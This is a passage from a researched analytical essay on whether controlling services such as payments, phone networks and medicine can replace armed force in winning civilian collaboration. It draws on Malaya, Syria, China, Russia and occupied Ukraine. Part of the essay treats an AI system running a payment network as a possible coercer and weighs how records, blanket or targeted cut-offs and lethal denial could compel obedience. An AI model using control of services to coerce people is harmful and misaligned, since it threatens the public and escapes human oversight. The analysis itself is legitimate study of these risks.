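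Most of the farmers went to settlements that became known as New Villages. According to BiblioAsia's *Civilians in the Crossfire*, barbed wire protected these villages, and special constables guarded them until the residents could form their own Home Guard. General food control began in June 1951. In areas where the guerrillas were active, shops could sell restricted goods only to people with identity cards and had to record every sale. Some households could not keep more than a week's supply of rice. Shopkeepers punctured tins as they sold them so that nobody could store the food, and police searched people and vehicles at the village gates. In a few places the government cooked all the rice in communal kitchens, because cooked rice spoils within a day in that climate. Troops had orders to shoot anyone who moved after curfew.

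The system was selective only in its ultimate target, the guerrillas. Rationing applied to every villager, whether or not they had ever given away any food. The government promised to lift the controls once an area was clear of guerrillas and its residents had shown that they would inform, so one person could not escape the restrictions by cooperating alone. Some measures were collective punishment. The Week's *Malaya* (2025) describes how General Gerald Templer, who took charge in 1952, imposed a 22-hour curfew on 20,000 people, cut off food supplies and closed their schools. British officials noted that the reduced rice rations could kill mothers and children through malnutrition.

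Rationing in Malaya did help villagers by giving them an excuse when guerrillas asked for food, since they had no spare rice and the police searched them at the gate. Denial can therefore provide some of the protection that collaborators need by making it obvious that they cannot help the other side, though in Malaya this depended on having police at the gate.

Food control took a lot of manpower. Malaya had more than 22,000 combat troops in early 1952, as well as police and Home Guards. At the start of a major operation, soldiers surrounded the villages before dawn while police confiscated surplus food. Hunger then forced the guerrillas to approach the villages for supplies, and patrols waited for them along the way. Operation Ginger, which began in 1958, used over 4,200 soldiers, police and other personnel for fifteen months. Little happened for about three months, but in the next twelve,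 222 guerrillas died, surrendered or were captured, about one for every nineteen people deployed.

Sunderland argues that hunger and military pressure together weakened the guerrillas' will to fight. Komer (1972), in *The Malayan Emergency in Retrospect*, considers the campaign remarkably cheap, at under $800 million over twelve years. But the government never relied on food control alone. It also detained tens of thousands of people without trial and deported over 30,000, according to *The Emergency 1948–1960*.

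Historians disagree about how much food control and resettlement contributed. Karl Hack argues that these measures had turned the war in the government's favour by mid-1952. He says they pushed the communist party into its resolutions of October 1951, under which it reduced attacks and put more effort into political work. He relies partly on the recollections of the party's leader, Chin Peng.

Stubbs (2025), in *Debating the Malayan Emergency*, thinks this gives the early programme too much credit. At the end of 1952, only 17 of the 180 New Villages that needed perimeter lights had them. Home Guards often carried batons because there were too few shotguns, and food easily reached the guerrillas. None of the nearly 250 guerrillas who surrendered in 1950 and 1951 gave hunger as the reason. In early 1955, after the controls had improved, 29 percent of those who surrendered gave that reason.

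Stubbs cites many specialists who think the party changed course mainly because its violence had alienated people. Its fighters had slashed rubber trees, firebombed buses and confiscated identity cards. These attacks could have weakened the government's control of the population, especially once people needed identity cards to buy food, but they also damaged villagers' livelihoods. An actor that controls services may therefore be partly protected from sabotage, because sabotage hurts everyone who uses those services. Relying on that protection would be risky, because the guerrillas kept up the attacks for about three years before changing course.

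Stubbs also points to weak communist leadership, better conditions in the villages after 1952, independence, and luck. The Korean War quadrupled rubber prices and doubled the government's revenue just as resettlement began. He thinks such conditions together ended the insurgency and that none was decisive alone.

This dispute does little to weaken the view that denial needs force. If Stubbs is right, food control was weak in 1951 because the fences, lights and guards were inadequate, which is what the view predicts. It is much harder to say how much hunger contributed to the later successes, because ambushes and political reforms happened at the same time.

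Force was not enough to make resettlement succeed, either. R. Marston, whom Stubbs quotes, reviewed similar policies in Vietnam, Algeria, Mozambique and Rhodesia, and concluded that Malaya was the only modern campaign in which resettlement had been part of a success. Resettlement could still produce compliance in a war that the government was losing. Kalyvas notes that forced evacuation in Vietnam made many peasants more sympathetic to the Vietcong, but the refugee camps in government-held territory never became a security problem, and most refugees tended to collaborate with the authorities there.

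### Where no armed rival exists

Defenders of denial can reply that all this evidence comes from contested wars. The guerrillas in Malaya could smuggle food and attack people who refused to supply it, and the insurgents in Iraq could threaten anyone who dealt with the Americans. Where nobody can do these things, denial may need much less force behind it. Berman and Matanock limit their model to conflicts in which a government faces weaker rebels, so it does not cover places without rebels.

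Kalyvas's comparison of Mozambique and Tanzania supports this reply. Both governments moved peasants into new villages, which the peasants deeply disliked. In Mozambique, thousands joined the RENAMO rebels, which gave them a chance to destroy the villages, but they joined only after RENAMO had gained enough military control to keep the army out. In Tanzania, no armed group challenged the state, and no insurgency followed. Resentment alone was not enough to produce armed defection. However, Tanzania's government had its own soldiers and police, so the comparison does not show what happens without force.

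Another limitation of the aid studies is that they mostly measure the effect of adding a clinic or a road, not of taking away a service that people already relied on. Losing a bank account in a peaceful city could easily matter more than gaining a new well in a war zone. If so, denial can do more than the modest effects of aid suggest.

Without a rival, the problem of reprisals disappears, but people could still trade in cash, shelter friends who had been cut off or break into a substation. Preventing this would take some force, though the actor might not have to supply it. Police in most countries already protect power stations and data centres from intruders on the owners' behalf. An actor that controlled such a site could benefit from that protection without commanding the police, as long as they still treated it as the rightful operator.

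## The view that the civil-war comparison fails

The first two views both take Kalyvas's theory as a guide and disagree about whether an actor without soldiers can meet its conditions. A third view is that the theory predicts little about such an actor either way. Kalyvas defines civil war as armed combat between parties that were subject to a common authority when the fighting began, and he treats the lack of a monopoly of violence as its defining feature. A company or an AI system that runs a payment network in a peaceful country is not fighting anyone for territory, so people may help it or refuse for reasons that have little to do with why Greek villagers informed on their neighbours.

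Kalyvas also argues that violence in war differs from violence in peace in kind as well as in scale. He quotes a former Greek insurgent, who said that workers can lose a strike three times and survive, but that people who choose armed rebellion risk everything they have. Someone who defies the operator of a payment network is usually in a position closer to the striker's.

### The seven routes without soldiers

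The table lists Kalyvas's seven routes from control to collaboration and, for each route, how much of it would still work for an actor that controlled services but had nobody to use force. These assessments are inferences from how each route works, since Kalyvas did not study such an actor.

| Route | Without armed presence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Weaker | The controller can make refusal costly, but it cannot seize or stop someone who accepts the loss. |
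| Shielding | Largely gone | Freezing an attacker's bank account does not stop him at a collaborator's door. |
| Mechanical ascription | Possible but slow | People may rely without much thought on the only supplier they have ever known, though using a service takes less commitment than joining an army. |
| Credibility of rule | Depends on expectations | People have reason to help a controller that they expect to last and to avoid one that they expect to fall. |
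| Benefits | Possibly stronger | A network can pay people in places where no official could safely open an office. |
| Monitoring | Possibly stronger | A network records transactions wherever it operates, whereas a garrison sees mostly what happens near its posts. |
| Self-reinforcement | Mostly gone | Occupied towns drew closer to their occupiers partly because the other side threatened them, and a payment system's users seldom face that. |

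The argument that a network operator can monitor people better than an army in a civil war is fairly good. In the Mekong Delta, the Vietcong first neutralised the government's posts. Intelligence then stopped coming in, and the larger army units became ineffective. A network operator has no village posts to lose, although it could lose cables and data centres.

Benefits are less certain. Kalyvas says programmes meant to win loyalty are "guaranteed to fail" without control. He also thinks lasting loyalty is hard to win in a civil war because more than one side competes for it. That second reason would not apply to a supplier with no competitor, which could go on paying people for years.

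Credibility may be the hardest to judge. In February 1949, a British report from southern Greece described civilians in former guerrilla areas as surly and suspicious for the first few days after government troops arrived. Once they realised that the troops meant to stay, they became much more cooperative, particularly in providing intelligence. People dealing with a controller of services would look for other signs, such as whether the government could regain control of the services or a competing provider was about to open. If they were unsure, they might comply but refuse active help, because they could stop complying if the controller fell but could not take back a denunciation.

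Five of the seven routes therefore survive in some form. Shielding and self-reinforcement, which mostly disappear, matter only if there is a rival.

### If there is no rival

When a supplier has no rival, people have no other side to help, so the most they can do against it is refuse its demands. They may not even do that, since Kalyvas notes that having no alternative often leads people to collaborate whether or not they are satisfied.

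The prediction that indiscriminate punishment backfires is also weaker here, because Kalyvas limits it to places where civilians can turn to a rival. A supplier with no rival could cut off a whole district and anger everyone there without strengthening an enemy. Residents would still have no reason to obey, but the cutoff might satisfy a supplier that only wanted to stop them from organising.

However, a controller without soldiers will seldom be the only power in a country. Unless the controller is the government or works with it, the government is a potential rival with police, courts and usually an army. A customer could report the controller's threats to the police, which would be defection in much the same sense as in a war. The controller has no rival only if the authorities don't know what it is doing, depend on it too much to act, or support it, in which case it has force behind it.

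### If the controller does not need local help

Armies in Kalyvas's account seek collaboration because they need information, food and recruits from local people. Zhukov (2017), in *External Resources and Indiscriminate Violence*, models what happens when some of these come from elsewhere. A government and a rebel group fight over a civilian population. Each uses violence with intensity ρ, of which a share θ hits the other side's supporters and the rest hits neutral civilians. Civilians want safety, so they join a side more readily when its supporters suffer less. The government's following grows at the rate

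μC + (1 − d)α − ρ<sub>R</sub>θ<sub>R</sub> − u.

Here C is the number of neutral civilians and μ is the rate at which they join the government. The government receives outside support α, of which the rebels intercept a share d. The last two terms are the government's losses to the rebels' selective violence and to natural deaths. A similar expression describes the rebels.

Without outside support, the side that inflicts more selective violence wins. If both sides fight with an intensity of 1, but 70 percent of the rebels' violence hits the right people compared with 30 percent of the government's, the rebels win. Now suppose the government also has outside support of 0.6, and ignore natural deaths. By Zhukov's formula, the government can hold on as long as about 0.47 of that 0.6 gets through, so the rebels have to intercept more than 22 percent of it to prevent a government victory. An advantage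 in selective violence is then no longer necessary for winning, and it may not be sufficient either if the rebels have outside support of their own.

A service controller that has customers in other countries, or enough money to hire contractors from elsewhere, is like a government with a large α. It can survive being inaccurate and unpopular in any one place, so a theory about who gets local cooperation will explain less about how it behaves or whether it lasts. It would still need local informants, since Zhukov points out that their tips, unlike food and fuel, cannot come from outside. If a network's own records could replace those tips, the controller would need local people even less.

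The model's result also depends on there being two sides. Zhukov finds that at least one side is always safer to join than staying neutral, although his proof assumes that the two accuracy rates add up to one. Without the rebels, the government's supporters would have nothing to fear, and neutral people would suffer only from the government's mistakes. A government that made no mistakes would give them no reason to stop being neutral unless it punished neutrality itself. This suggests that a controller without a rival could easily get people to avoid offending it, but would have to demand active help explicitly.

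Needing people less does not make an actor treat them better. Zhukov tests his argument on German-occupied Belarus, where partisans derailed more than 11,000 trains between 1941 and 1944 and the Germans burned over 8,500 villages. He estimates that derailments reduced German killings of civilians in a district by 45 percent in the following month, while attacks on garrisons and troops increased them by 136 percent. Derailments left the Germans with fewer supplies for reprisals and a greater need for local labour to repair the track.

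After partisans destroyed the junction at Slavnoe in August 1942, the German high command ordered the army to burn the villages near it. General Johann-Georg Richert later told a war crimes tribunal that he had objected because "We needed that population to clear the railroad tracks." The army spared the villages but shot 100 people. Richert had an obvious motive to present himself as a moderating influence, but the wider pattern fits his account. The air force, which depended less on railways, readily burned villages near derailments.

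Partisans did not choose their targets at random, so Zhukov also compared 1,014 otherwise similar villages before and after a wave of derailments in August 1943. Over three months, reprisals fell more in villages near the sabotage than in the others, by about seven deaths and 28 burned houses per village. There is good evidence that occupiers limit reprisals when they need local labour, at least in a foreign occupation, the setting Zhukov thinks his model fits best.

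A service controller that did not depend on anyone in a district would have little reason to distinguish between the people who lived there. It might cut them all off, because that takes less work than figuring out who deserves it. It would have more reason to be selective if it relied on local technicians, or if local people could interrupt its power supply.

### Services for everyone

The theory treats benefits as a way to gain loyalty, but Stewart (2017), in *Civil War as State-Making*, asks why some armed groups also serve people who will never support them. About 70 percent of rebel groups that hold territory provide no services or limit them to actual and likely supporters. The Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone, for example, gave free medical care to its own fighters and offered schooling and treatment in areas it firmly controlled.

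The Eritrean People's Liberation Front, which fought for independence from Ethiopia, was much less selective. By 1978 its medical services covered almost 1.6 million Eritreans. By 1990 it was giving medical treatment, food, shelter and basic education to tens of thousands of Ethiopian prisoners of war, even though they strained its resources.

Stewart argues that secessionists provide services to everyone because doing so supports their claim to statehood at home and abroad, and her comparison of many rebel groups fits this explanation. In a later book, she puts more weight on how far rebels want to transform society. Its chapter *The Eritrean Liberation Struggle* (Stewart, 2021) compares the Eritrean People's Liberation Front with a rival, the Eritrean Liberation Front. The two groups had similar organisations, operated in the same place at the same time, and knew equally well how the Chinese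 communists had governed during China's civil war. But they had different goals and governed differently.

The book's reviewers in *Roundtable 14-6*, Thomas, Lee and colleagues (2022), mostly find this convincing. But Paul Staniland, one of the reviewers, objects that Stewart's measure of how transformative a group's goals are includes elements of how it governs, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Melissa Lee points out that Stewart also drops the assumption that civilians always want the services on offer. Parents can ask for schooling, for instance, but rulers can also impose it to teach loyalty.

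If Stewart is right about either motive, a supplier may lose something by cutting off a person who disobeys. A group that wants recognition as a state looks less like one when it turns patients away. Businesses have reason to serve everyone because customers pay. That an actor provides services is therefore weak evidence that it wants collaboration in return.

But serving everyone can be a way of gaining power over them. *Healthcare of the Eritrean People's Liberation Front and its Politicization, 1970–1991* (2019) describes how the front used healthcare to enter communities, spread its ideology and draw people into the struggle, sometimes with coercion. Universal provision also makes people depend on a service, which would make a later threat to withdraw it effective. Stewart's evidence is a good reason not to assume that every service is offered in exchange for help, but it doesn't show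 that a universal service will stay unconditional.

### When denial kills

The comparison between denial and violence also depends on being able to tell them apart. Kalyvas first defines violence broadly as "the deliberate infliction of harm on people", then narrows it to physical violence. He excludes social and economic oppression, and notes that famine and disease also kill civilians in civil wars but are not necessarily violence. Yet his list of physical violence includes pillage and robbery. His definition therefore counts a soldier's theft of a family's savings as violence but not a bank's freezing of them, although both leave the family equally poor.

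The distinction between denying services and using violence is harder to defend when the loss is fatal. American forces fighting in the Philippines around 1900 moved thousands of people into "protected zones", where as many as 11,000 died from causes that included malnutrition, disease and poor sanitation. Soldiers ran those zones, but some lethal forms of denial don't require anyone armed where the harm occurs. For example, a pharmacy computer could block the release of insulin. Russian authorities have withheld medicine in occupied Ukraine, though they also have soldiers there.

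Whether a cut-off is lethal can depend on the customer. Losing electricity for a night is a nuisance to most households but may kill someone who relies on a machine to breathe. An operator might not know which kind of household it was disconnecting, and Kalyvas counts only intentional harm as violence, so such a death might not count.

Lethal denial is also slower than shooting, so the target may still help the rival before dying. In the game by Kikuta and colleagues, if defection is worth 0.5 to the defector, the actor would then have to find the right person more than half the time, instead of one time in three.

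If we distinguish denial from violence by the means used, withholding insulin counts as denial, and the claim that denial can replace violence becomes much stronger, because an actor could threaten people's lives without any soldiers. If we distinguish them by the harm done, withholding insulin is violence by another method. The question is then whether lesser losses, such as a frozen account or a cancelled permit, can produce the same collaboration, and evidence from lethal cut-offs would not answer it.

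The means matter more when working out what an actor without soldiers could do, because it lacks people who can use force. But calling such an actor non-violent would be misleading if its power rested on threats to withhold life-saving medicine.

### The theory without the war

Defenders of the comparison can reply that Kalyvas's theory is fundamentally about conditional punishment and protection, neither of which requires a war. Kalyvas writes that effective coercion targets people for their actions, "very much like law enforcement".

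He also applies the link between control and support to the Spanish Inquisition. The historian Henry Kamen found that the Inquisition failed to frighten most Spaniards partly because it was absent from most places, and one inquisitor could not regularly visit the vast area assigned to him. A network operator would not need to travel to see what people were buying, though it would need some way to make them care about the penalty.

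This reply answers much of the objection. Having no rival only makes cooperation easier to obtain. Outside resources change how much an actor wants local help, but not how people respond when the actor threatens them. And if a service goes to everyone unconditionally, the theory gives no reason to expect it to produce obedience.

The civil-war evidence supports the theory less as the theory becomes more general. Kalyvas extended research on crime with evidence from places where armed groups competed. That evidence gives good reasons to ask whether those who control services can identify defectors and protect their helpers, but it cannot show that losing a bank account would influence people as much as the risk of being shot.

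## Can denial be aimed at the right people?

The case for denial rests on the assumption that a payments or phone company's records can replace the informers armies rely on. The first dispute is whether those records identify defectors accurately enough.

### What records show and what they miss

Payment records show who paid whom, how much and when. A phone company can tell roughly where each phone is and which numbers it calls, and a messaging company may be able to read what its users write.

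Records work best when the conduct that the actor wants to punish is clearly documented. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) gives the example of Venezuela, where in 2004 Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. It distributed their names to government offices in an easy-to-use computer program called Maisanta. Research that Xu cites found that the listed opponents' earnings fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. This is close to selective denial, and the government did not need informers to find its targets. But lower earnings do not show that any of these people later helped the government.

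Helping an armed rival seldom leaves such a clear record. A shopkeeper who sells rice to a guerrilla for cash does not appear in any account. A transfer to a cousin who fights for the rebels might be a contribution or a loan repayment. Records also identify accounts rather than people, so if a man reports troop movements on his mother's phone, his mother loses her line.

Records do not reveal private loyalty either, but that matters less to an actor that only wants compliance, because it can punish what people do and ignore what they think. Loyalty matters more to an actor looking for active help, because it has to decide whom to trust. Informers also make mistakes, and Xu points out that digital surveillance may be more accurate than human agents who are biased or malicious.

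If defectors are rare, even fairly accurate records will mostly pick out the wrong people. In the earlier worked example, the actor punished 60 percent of defectors (p) and 5 percent of cooperators (q). At those rates, if 10,000 of a network's million customers were helping a rival, the operator would cut off 6,000 defectors and 49,500 other people, so only about one in nine of those who lost service would have helped the rival. The threat could still work in principle, since defectors would be twelve times as likely as anyone else to lose service. But people judge a threat partly by the cases they hear about, and most of those would involve innocent people.

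### Better information and more arrests in China

Xu mainly studies what a dictatorship does when it gets better information about its citizens. In his theory, rulers fear protests that bring together a few radicals and many moderates. They would like to stop the radicals but cannot identify them, because people hide their opinions. Instead, they spend money on welfare and public services for everyone, which does not win over the radicals but makes moderates less likely to join them. Once surveillance makes radicals easy enough to find, repressing them takes fewer resources than keeping everyone else content. The theory therefore predicts that better surveillance will lead to more targeted repression and less general spending.

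He tests this on the Golden Shield Project, China's police surveillance system. The first phase linked population databases to internet monitoring and to identity card scanners in places such as hotels and railway stations. If someone on a police blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to petition the central government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

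Some counties got the system before others, so Xu could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in counties with the system to changes over the same period in counties without it. If police spending rose by 30 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second, for example, Xu would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to surveillance. Permanent differences between counties, such as one being more rebellious than another, cancel out. The design requires that both groups would have followed the same trend without the system, and Xu finds that their trends were similar beforehand.

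Counties that had completed the first phase by 2005 later spent an estimated 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. Past repression might have influenced where the system arrived first, so Xu also ran a model that accounts for the previous year's spending. That model gives an increase of 3.6 percent, which he treats as a lower bound.

To measure repression more directly, Xu used a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Counties with the new cameras detained about 0.1 more activists a year than they otherwise would have, or only one more for every ten counties. But the average was 0.13 per county, so the number nearly doubled. The effect remains when Xu leaves out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest, although the more conservative of his two models then gives an increase of only 0.04.

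General spending, by contrast, was lower than the comparison implied, by about 31 million yuan a year per county for welfare and about 10 million for agriculture. Security spending was about 29 million yuan higher. Welfare spending still grew in counties with the system, but more slowly than elsewhere. Xu doubts that the money was simply shifted to security, because other spending fell short by about 60 percent more than security spending rose. The camera programme was also associated with 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds, but had no detectable effect on the number of school pupils or welfare centres.

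These results count against the idea that denial will replace force once an actor has good enough records, because the Chinese authorities arrested more people after they got better information. The slower growth in welfare was not selective denial, since it affected residents regardless of what they had done. However, Xu studied a system designed for the police, who could be expected to use it for arrests. His data do not cover frozen accounts or refused permits, which may have increased too. The results come from a government with police, and an actor without police could not have chosen to make more arrests.

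The difference in detentions between counties with and without the cameras had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the authorities may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from surveillance, but he cannot tell which. If people had learned to hide, denial would probably also become less accurate over time, because customers would learn which payments attract attention.

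Surveillance did not remove the need for people on the ground either. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang on grid workers, who monitor households and mediate disputes for Chinese local governments. The work can be risky or tedious, and their superiors used to have little idea whether they were doing it. Many cities now require them to carry phones that track their movements and to upload live photographs from their patrols. Using 51,611 government procurement contracts, Zhang and his team found that protests fell in cities that introduced this kind of monitoring. They call this a "two-layer panopticon" because the government watches its own workers as well as the public.

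The finding is mainly about monitoring grid workers, who themselves monitor residents, and Zhang starts from the premise that information alone does not prevent protest. The finding also suggests that records are most reliable when they can be checked against an assigned task. A grid worker has a defined route, and a phone can show whether he walked it, so a superior could dock his pay with little risk of punishing the wrong person. An ordinary resident has no assigned route, so the same location data would be much weaker evidence of whether that resident was helping a rival.

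### Internet access and killing in Syria

The Syrian civil war is a harder test because the government did not control much of the country. In 2011, internet access depended mainly on one state-owned provider, so the government could monitor users or disconnect them. The political scientist Anita Gohdes asked how the government's choice between monitoring and disconnecting users related to the way it killed people.

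In provinces with full internet access, about one in four killings by the government was targeted, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none, according to early results from Gohdes (2014). Her later book uses a database of state violence from 2011 to 2015, and her summary of it in a CPH Tech Policy Brief reports the same pattern. Violence tended to be highly targeted where the government left the internet on and monitored it, while more of the violence was indiscriminate where the government slowed or cut the connection.

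Gohdes argues that online surveillance helps the government identify whom to target, while a shutdown stops its opponents from organising but also cuts off that information. Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence* quotes her as saying that surveillance helps "in particular in areas not fully controlled by the regime". She also found that surveillance mattered less where the government had forces on the ground and could gather intelligence in the usual way. This is good evidence that records can partly replace local informers, and it weakens Kalyvas's argument that an actor must control a place to identify its enemies there.

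The Syrian government still used the information to kill people, so the case does not show that denial could have replaced violence. It also used force to get some of the information, detaining people to obtain their Facebook and Twitter passwords. And if only one killing in four was targeted even with full access, most killings there were not aimed at particular individuals.

The relationship between internet cuts and indiscriminate violence may not be entirely causal, because the government chose where and when to cut access. EFF, a digital rights group, reports Gohdes's finding that government killings rose sharply just before and during nationwide shutdowns between March 2011 and September 2013. She thinks the government timed shutdowns to coincide with offensives. If so, some places may have seen more indiscriminate violence because the army was attacking them, not because the government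 could no longer track its targets.

The same trade-off applies to denial. Once an operator disconnects someone, that person stops producing records, so it is harder to identify their contacts or tell whether they have started to cooperate. An operator might do better to leave a suspect's phone on and listen, if listening is worth more than the penalty.

### When Russian banks blocked the wrong cards

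On 1 January 2026, a new Russian central bank rule increased the number of signs that banks must treat as possible fraud from six to twelve. The signs include an amount or a time of day that is unusual for the customer, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti's *Лантратова назвала причины блокировки банковских переводов* (2026). Banks can use these signs to identify unusual payments, but not to establish that anyone has done something wrong.

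Many customers soon could not use their accounts. Business Magazine's *Russian Banks Blocked About 3 Million Cards and Accounts in January* (2026) summarises a report in the newspaper Kommersant, in which experts blamed the longer list and highly automated systems set to maximum sensitivity. Topping up an online marketplace account several times in a row could be enough to attract scrutiny. The self-employed, freelancers and relatives of elderly people suffered most, because they regularly receive transfers.

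According to a widely repeated figure, banks restricted 2 to 3 million people in the first weeks of January. The Moscow Times' *Russians Turn to Cash* (2026) traces the figure to the cybersecurity firm Informzashchita and puts it at 1 to 2 percent of active bank clients. Business Magazine compares it with an earlier average of about 330,000 blocked transactions a month, although that average counts transactions rather than people.

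The Bank of Russia publishes no figures on frozen accounts, and its related figures do not show a surge. It reports that banks stopped 23.2 million transactions as fraudulent in the last quarter of 2025 and 16.8 million in the first quarter of 2026. Its *Complaints against banks and insurers decrease* (2026) reports that complaints about refused transactions and suspended online banking in the first quarter were 45.2 percent higher than a year earlier, but 12 percent lower than in the previous quarter. A short spike in January could disappear in a quarterly total, so these figures do not disprove the estimate. They do suggest that wrongful blocks were already a serious problem before the new rule. Business Magazine reports that in November 2025 the bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, admitted that "the stick had been bent too far in some places".

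Nobody has published the share of these blocks that were mistakes. In the worst case, every block was a mistake and banks blocked a random 1 to 2 percent of clients each month. About 11 to 22 percent of innocent clients would then lose access at least once a year. In the worked example, denial stopped working when the actor punished 35 percent of cooperators, so errors on this scale would not by themselves make the threat useless. The large banks also told Kommersant that they lifted most blocks on legitimate payments quickly, although someone listed in the central bank's database could wait up to 15 working days for a decision on removal.

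Confusion about the reasons may do more damage than the error rate. In March 2026, Nabiullina said that many people did not understand why banks had restricted their transactions or how to get the restrictions lifted, according to Interfax's *Central Bank of Russia recommends banks to improve customer service* (2026). BFM.ru's *Исследование* (2026) reports a study that found banks gave no reason in 20 percent of cases. A customer who doesn't know what triggered a block cannot avoid triggering another. Banks have a motive to be vague because explaining the rules helps fraudsters evade them. An actor trying to catch defectors would face the same problem.

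Some signs suggest that people turned to cash. The Moscow Times reports that they withdrew more than 1.6 trillion roubles in January, the most since March 2022. bne IntelliNews' *Alarm for Russian banking sector as cash withdrawals spike* adds that the cashless share of payments fell by three percentage points from December, and that 51 percent of survey respondents reported being asked to pay in cash in early 2026. But central bank data in Interfax's *Russia's money supply falls 1.4%* (2026) show that cash in circulation fell by 2.1 percent in January, as it usually does that month, so much of the withdrawn money must have returned to the banks. Mobile internet outages and closer tax checks also gave people reasons to use cash, so we can't say how much of the change came from blocked cards.

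The Russian banks were looking for fraud, not trying to make anyone collaborate. Fraud is probably easier to detect than secret help for a rival, because fraud has victims who report it to the bank and secret help does not. Banks can also learn from confirmed cases of fraud.

### Cutting off everyone

An actor that cannot tell whom to target might deny a service to everyone. Kalyvas expects indiscriminate violence to backfire when people can turn to a rival. Uganda's social media tax is a test of whether blanket denial backfires too. From July 2018, Ugandans had to pay 200 shillings, about five US cents, for each day they used social media. President Yoweri Museveni said he wanted to reduce gossip, but critics thought he wanted to silence the opposition before the next election.

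*Taxing dissent* (Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld 2019) estimated the tax's effect by comparing Uganda with a weighted mix of other African countries that had similar trends beforehand. The number of Twitter users fell by 13 percent, with a larger drop among poorer people. Yet tweets that mentioned protests and other collective action rose by 31 percent, and protests and riots rose by 47 percent.

Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest two reasons why the tax may have led to protests. It gave people a shared grievance to rally around. In the first ten days, over 30 percent of tweets about collective action contained the word "tax", compared with under 5 percent normally. The tax may also have driven away casual users while activists paid and stayed, leaving activists as a larger share of those on the network. They cannot say which reason mattered more, or rule out that something else in Uganda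 at the time caused the protests. They also measured only the short-term effect.

The tax resembles indiscriminate denial in that nobody could escape it by cooperating with the government. But anyone could regain access by paying, and a small charge is a much weaker penalty than a complete cut-off. Many of the protests were about the tax itself, so they are better evidence that blanket measures can create opposition than that they move people to a rival. The rival was also unarmed. He was the opposition leader Robert Kyagulanyi, a pop star who led protests against the tax and was later arrested several times by the police.

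The evidence on complete shutdowns is mixed. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld cite one study in which disruptions to communication networks were associated with more dissent, and work by Gohdes suggesting that disruptions make it harder for organised opposition groups to coordinate. They also cite a study in which China's sudden block on Instagram led people to seek out sensitive information they had not looked for before. During mass protests in November 2019, Iran's government cut off the internet for about a week while its security forces attacked protesters. Gohdes argues that the shutdown helped hide the violence and encouraged witnesses to stay silent even after the internet came back.

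Governments usually shut down networks when they already expect trouble, so a link between shutdowns and unrest does not prove that shutdowns cause it. In Iran it is also impossible to separate the effect of losing the internet from the effect of the shooting. Blanket denial can probably backfire, particularly when it is sudden and obvious, but the evidence that it usually does is weaker than the Ugandan figures alone suggest.

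### What would settle the question of accuracy

The most useful evidence would be measured error rates. In August 2026, researchers for a Russian union of platform workers proposed requiring banks to report how many of their blocks were false, according to Vechernyaya Kazan's *Банки в России предложили обязать делиться данными о ложных блокировках* (2026). They had counted 53,500 complaints about unjustified restrictions in a year, 93 percent more than before. Complaints are a poor measure of mistakes, because many people never complain and some who do may be guilty.

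Even a complete count of false blocks would leave out the offenders whom the banks missed. Testers could estimate how many were missed by making forbidden payments from ordinary-looking accounts and seeing how many the system caught. That could work for fraud, but it would be much harder for political defection, which can consist of a private conversation.

It would also help to know what people do after an operator wrongly cuts them off. Many automated systems give each transaction a risk score and block those above a fixed level. Researchers could compare customers who scored just above that level with those just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. If the blocked customers went back to using their accounts as before, an operator could tolerate a fair number of mistakes. If they moved to cash or borrowed accounts, its records would become less complete, making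 real defectors harder to detect.

Even when denial reaches the right people, it could change their behaviour without changing that of onlookers. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld cite a study of Saudi Arabia in which physical repression of prominent dissenters reduced criticism by those who were punished, but not the overall level of criticism. Researchers would therefore also need to follow the friends and neighbours of people who lost access, and find out whether they believed the person had done something to deserve it.

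## What denial achieves when soldiers or police stand behind it

Most of the actors discussed so far could use force as well as withhold services. People may have obeyed them out of fear of force rather than fear of losing services, so it is hard to tell whether denial added anything. Four recent cases allow a closer look. Russia has withheld services from residents of occupied Ukraine and from its own conscripts, Canada froze protesters' bank accounts, and China restricts the travel of people who ignore court judgments.

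### Russian passports in occupied Ukraine

Russia demands that residents of occupied parts of Ukraine become Russian citizens. Applicants must hand over biometric data and mobile phone information and swear an oath of loyalty, according to the Associated Press investigation *Russia imposes its passport on occupied Ukraine* (Hinnant, Stepanenko and colleagues, 2024).

Russia first did this in Crimea, which it annexed in 2014. It gave citizenship automatically to permanent residents, and anyone who refused lost rights to jobs, healthcare and property. Russia reported issuing 1.5 million passports there within nine months, though Ukrainians say people could still manage without one for years.

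In the territory it seized in 2022, Russia first made citizenship easier to get, with new laws that lifted the usual residency and income requirements from May of that year. Some residents applied eagerly, so Alena Lunova of ZMINA, a Ukrainian human rights group, exaggerates when she says in Meduza's *‘I took a Russian passport to live’* that nobody lined up for the passports. She says the lack of demand led the authorities to begin closing off the areas of life in which people could get by without one. A lawyer from the occupied city of Berdyansk told Hinnant and colleagues that a passport issued by August 2022 almost certainly belonged to someone pro-Russian, and that later ones were most certainly forced.

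In Rubizhne, a city in the Luhansk region, the occupiers gave humanitarian aid to everyone in July and August 2022. In September they announced that only people with the new passports would get it. Ukrainian cash machines had stopped working and Ukraine could not pay pensions there, so one resident's elderly relatives took citizenship to survive.

Russia then tightened the rules in stages. In April 2023, it decided to treat anyone who refused citizenship as stateless and make them register with its interior ministry. Officials threatened to withhold medical care and required a passport as part of the proof of home ownership. From January 2024, patients needed state health insurance, which only Russian citizens could get. Under another law, anyone still without a passport by July 2024 risked imprisonment as a foreigner. In March 2025, Vladimir Putin ordered the remaining Ukrainian citizens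 to "regulate their legal status" or leave by 10 September. Meduza, citing interviews by BBC News Russian, reports that since that deadline officials have refused medical treatment, schooling, jobs and pensions to anyone without a Russian passport.

This is selective denial even though the rule covers everyone, because each person can regain access by doing what Russia demands. A household in Malaya, by contrast, could not escape rationing by cooperating on its own. The identification problem also nearly disappears, since any hospital receptionist can see whether a patient has a Russian passport.

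### How many people took passports

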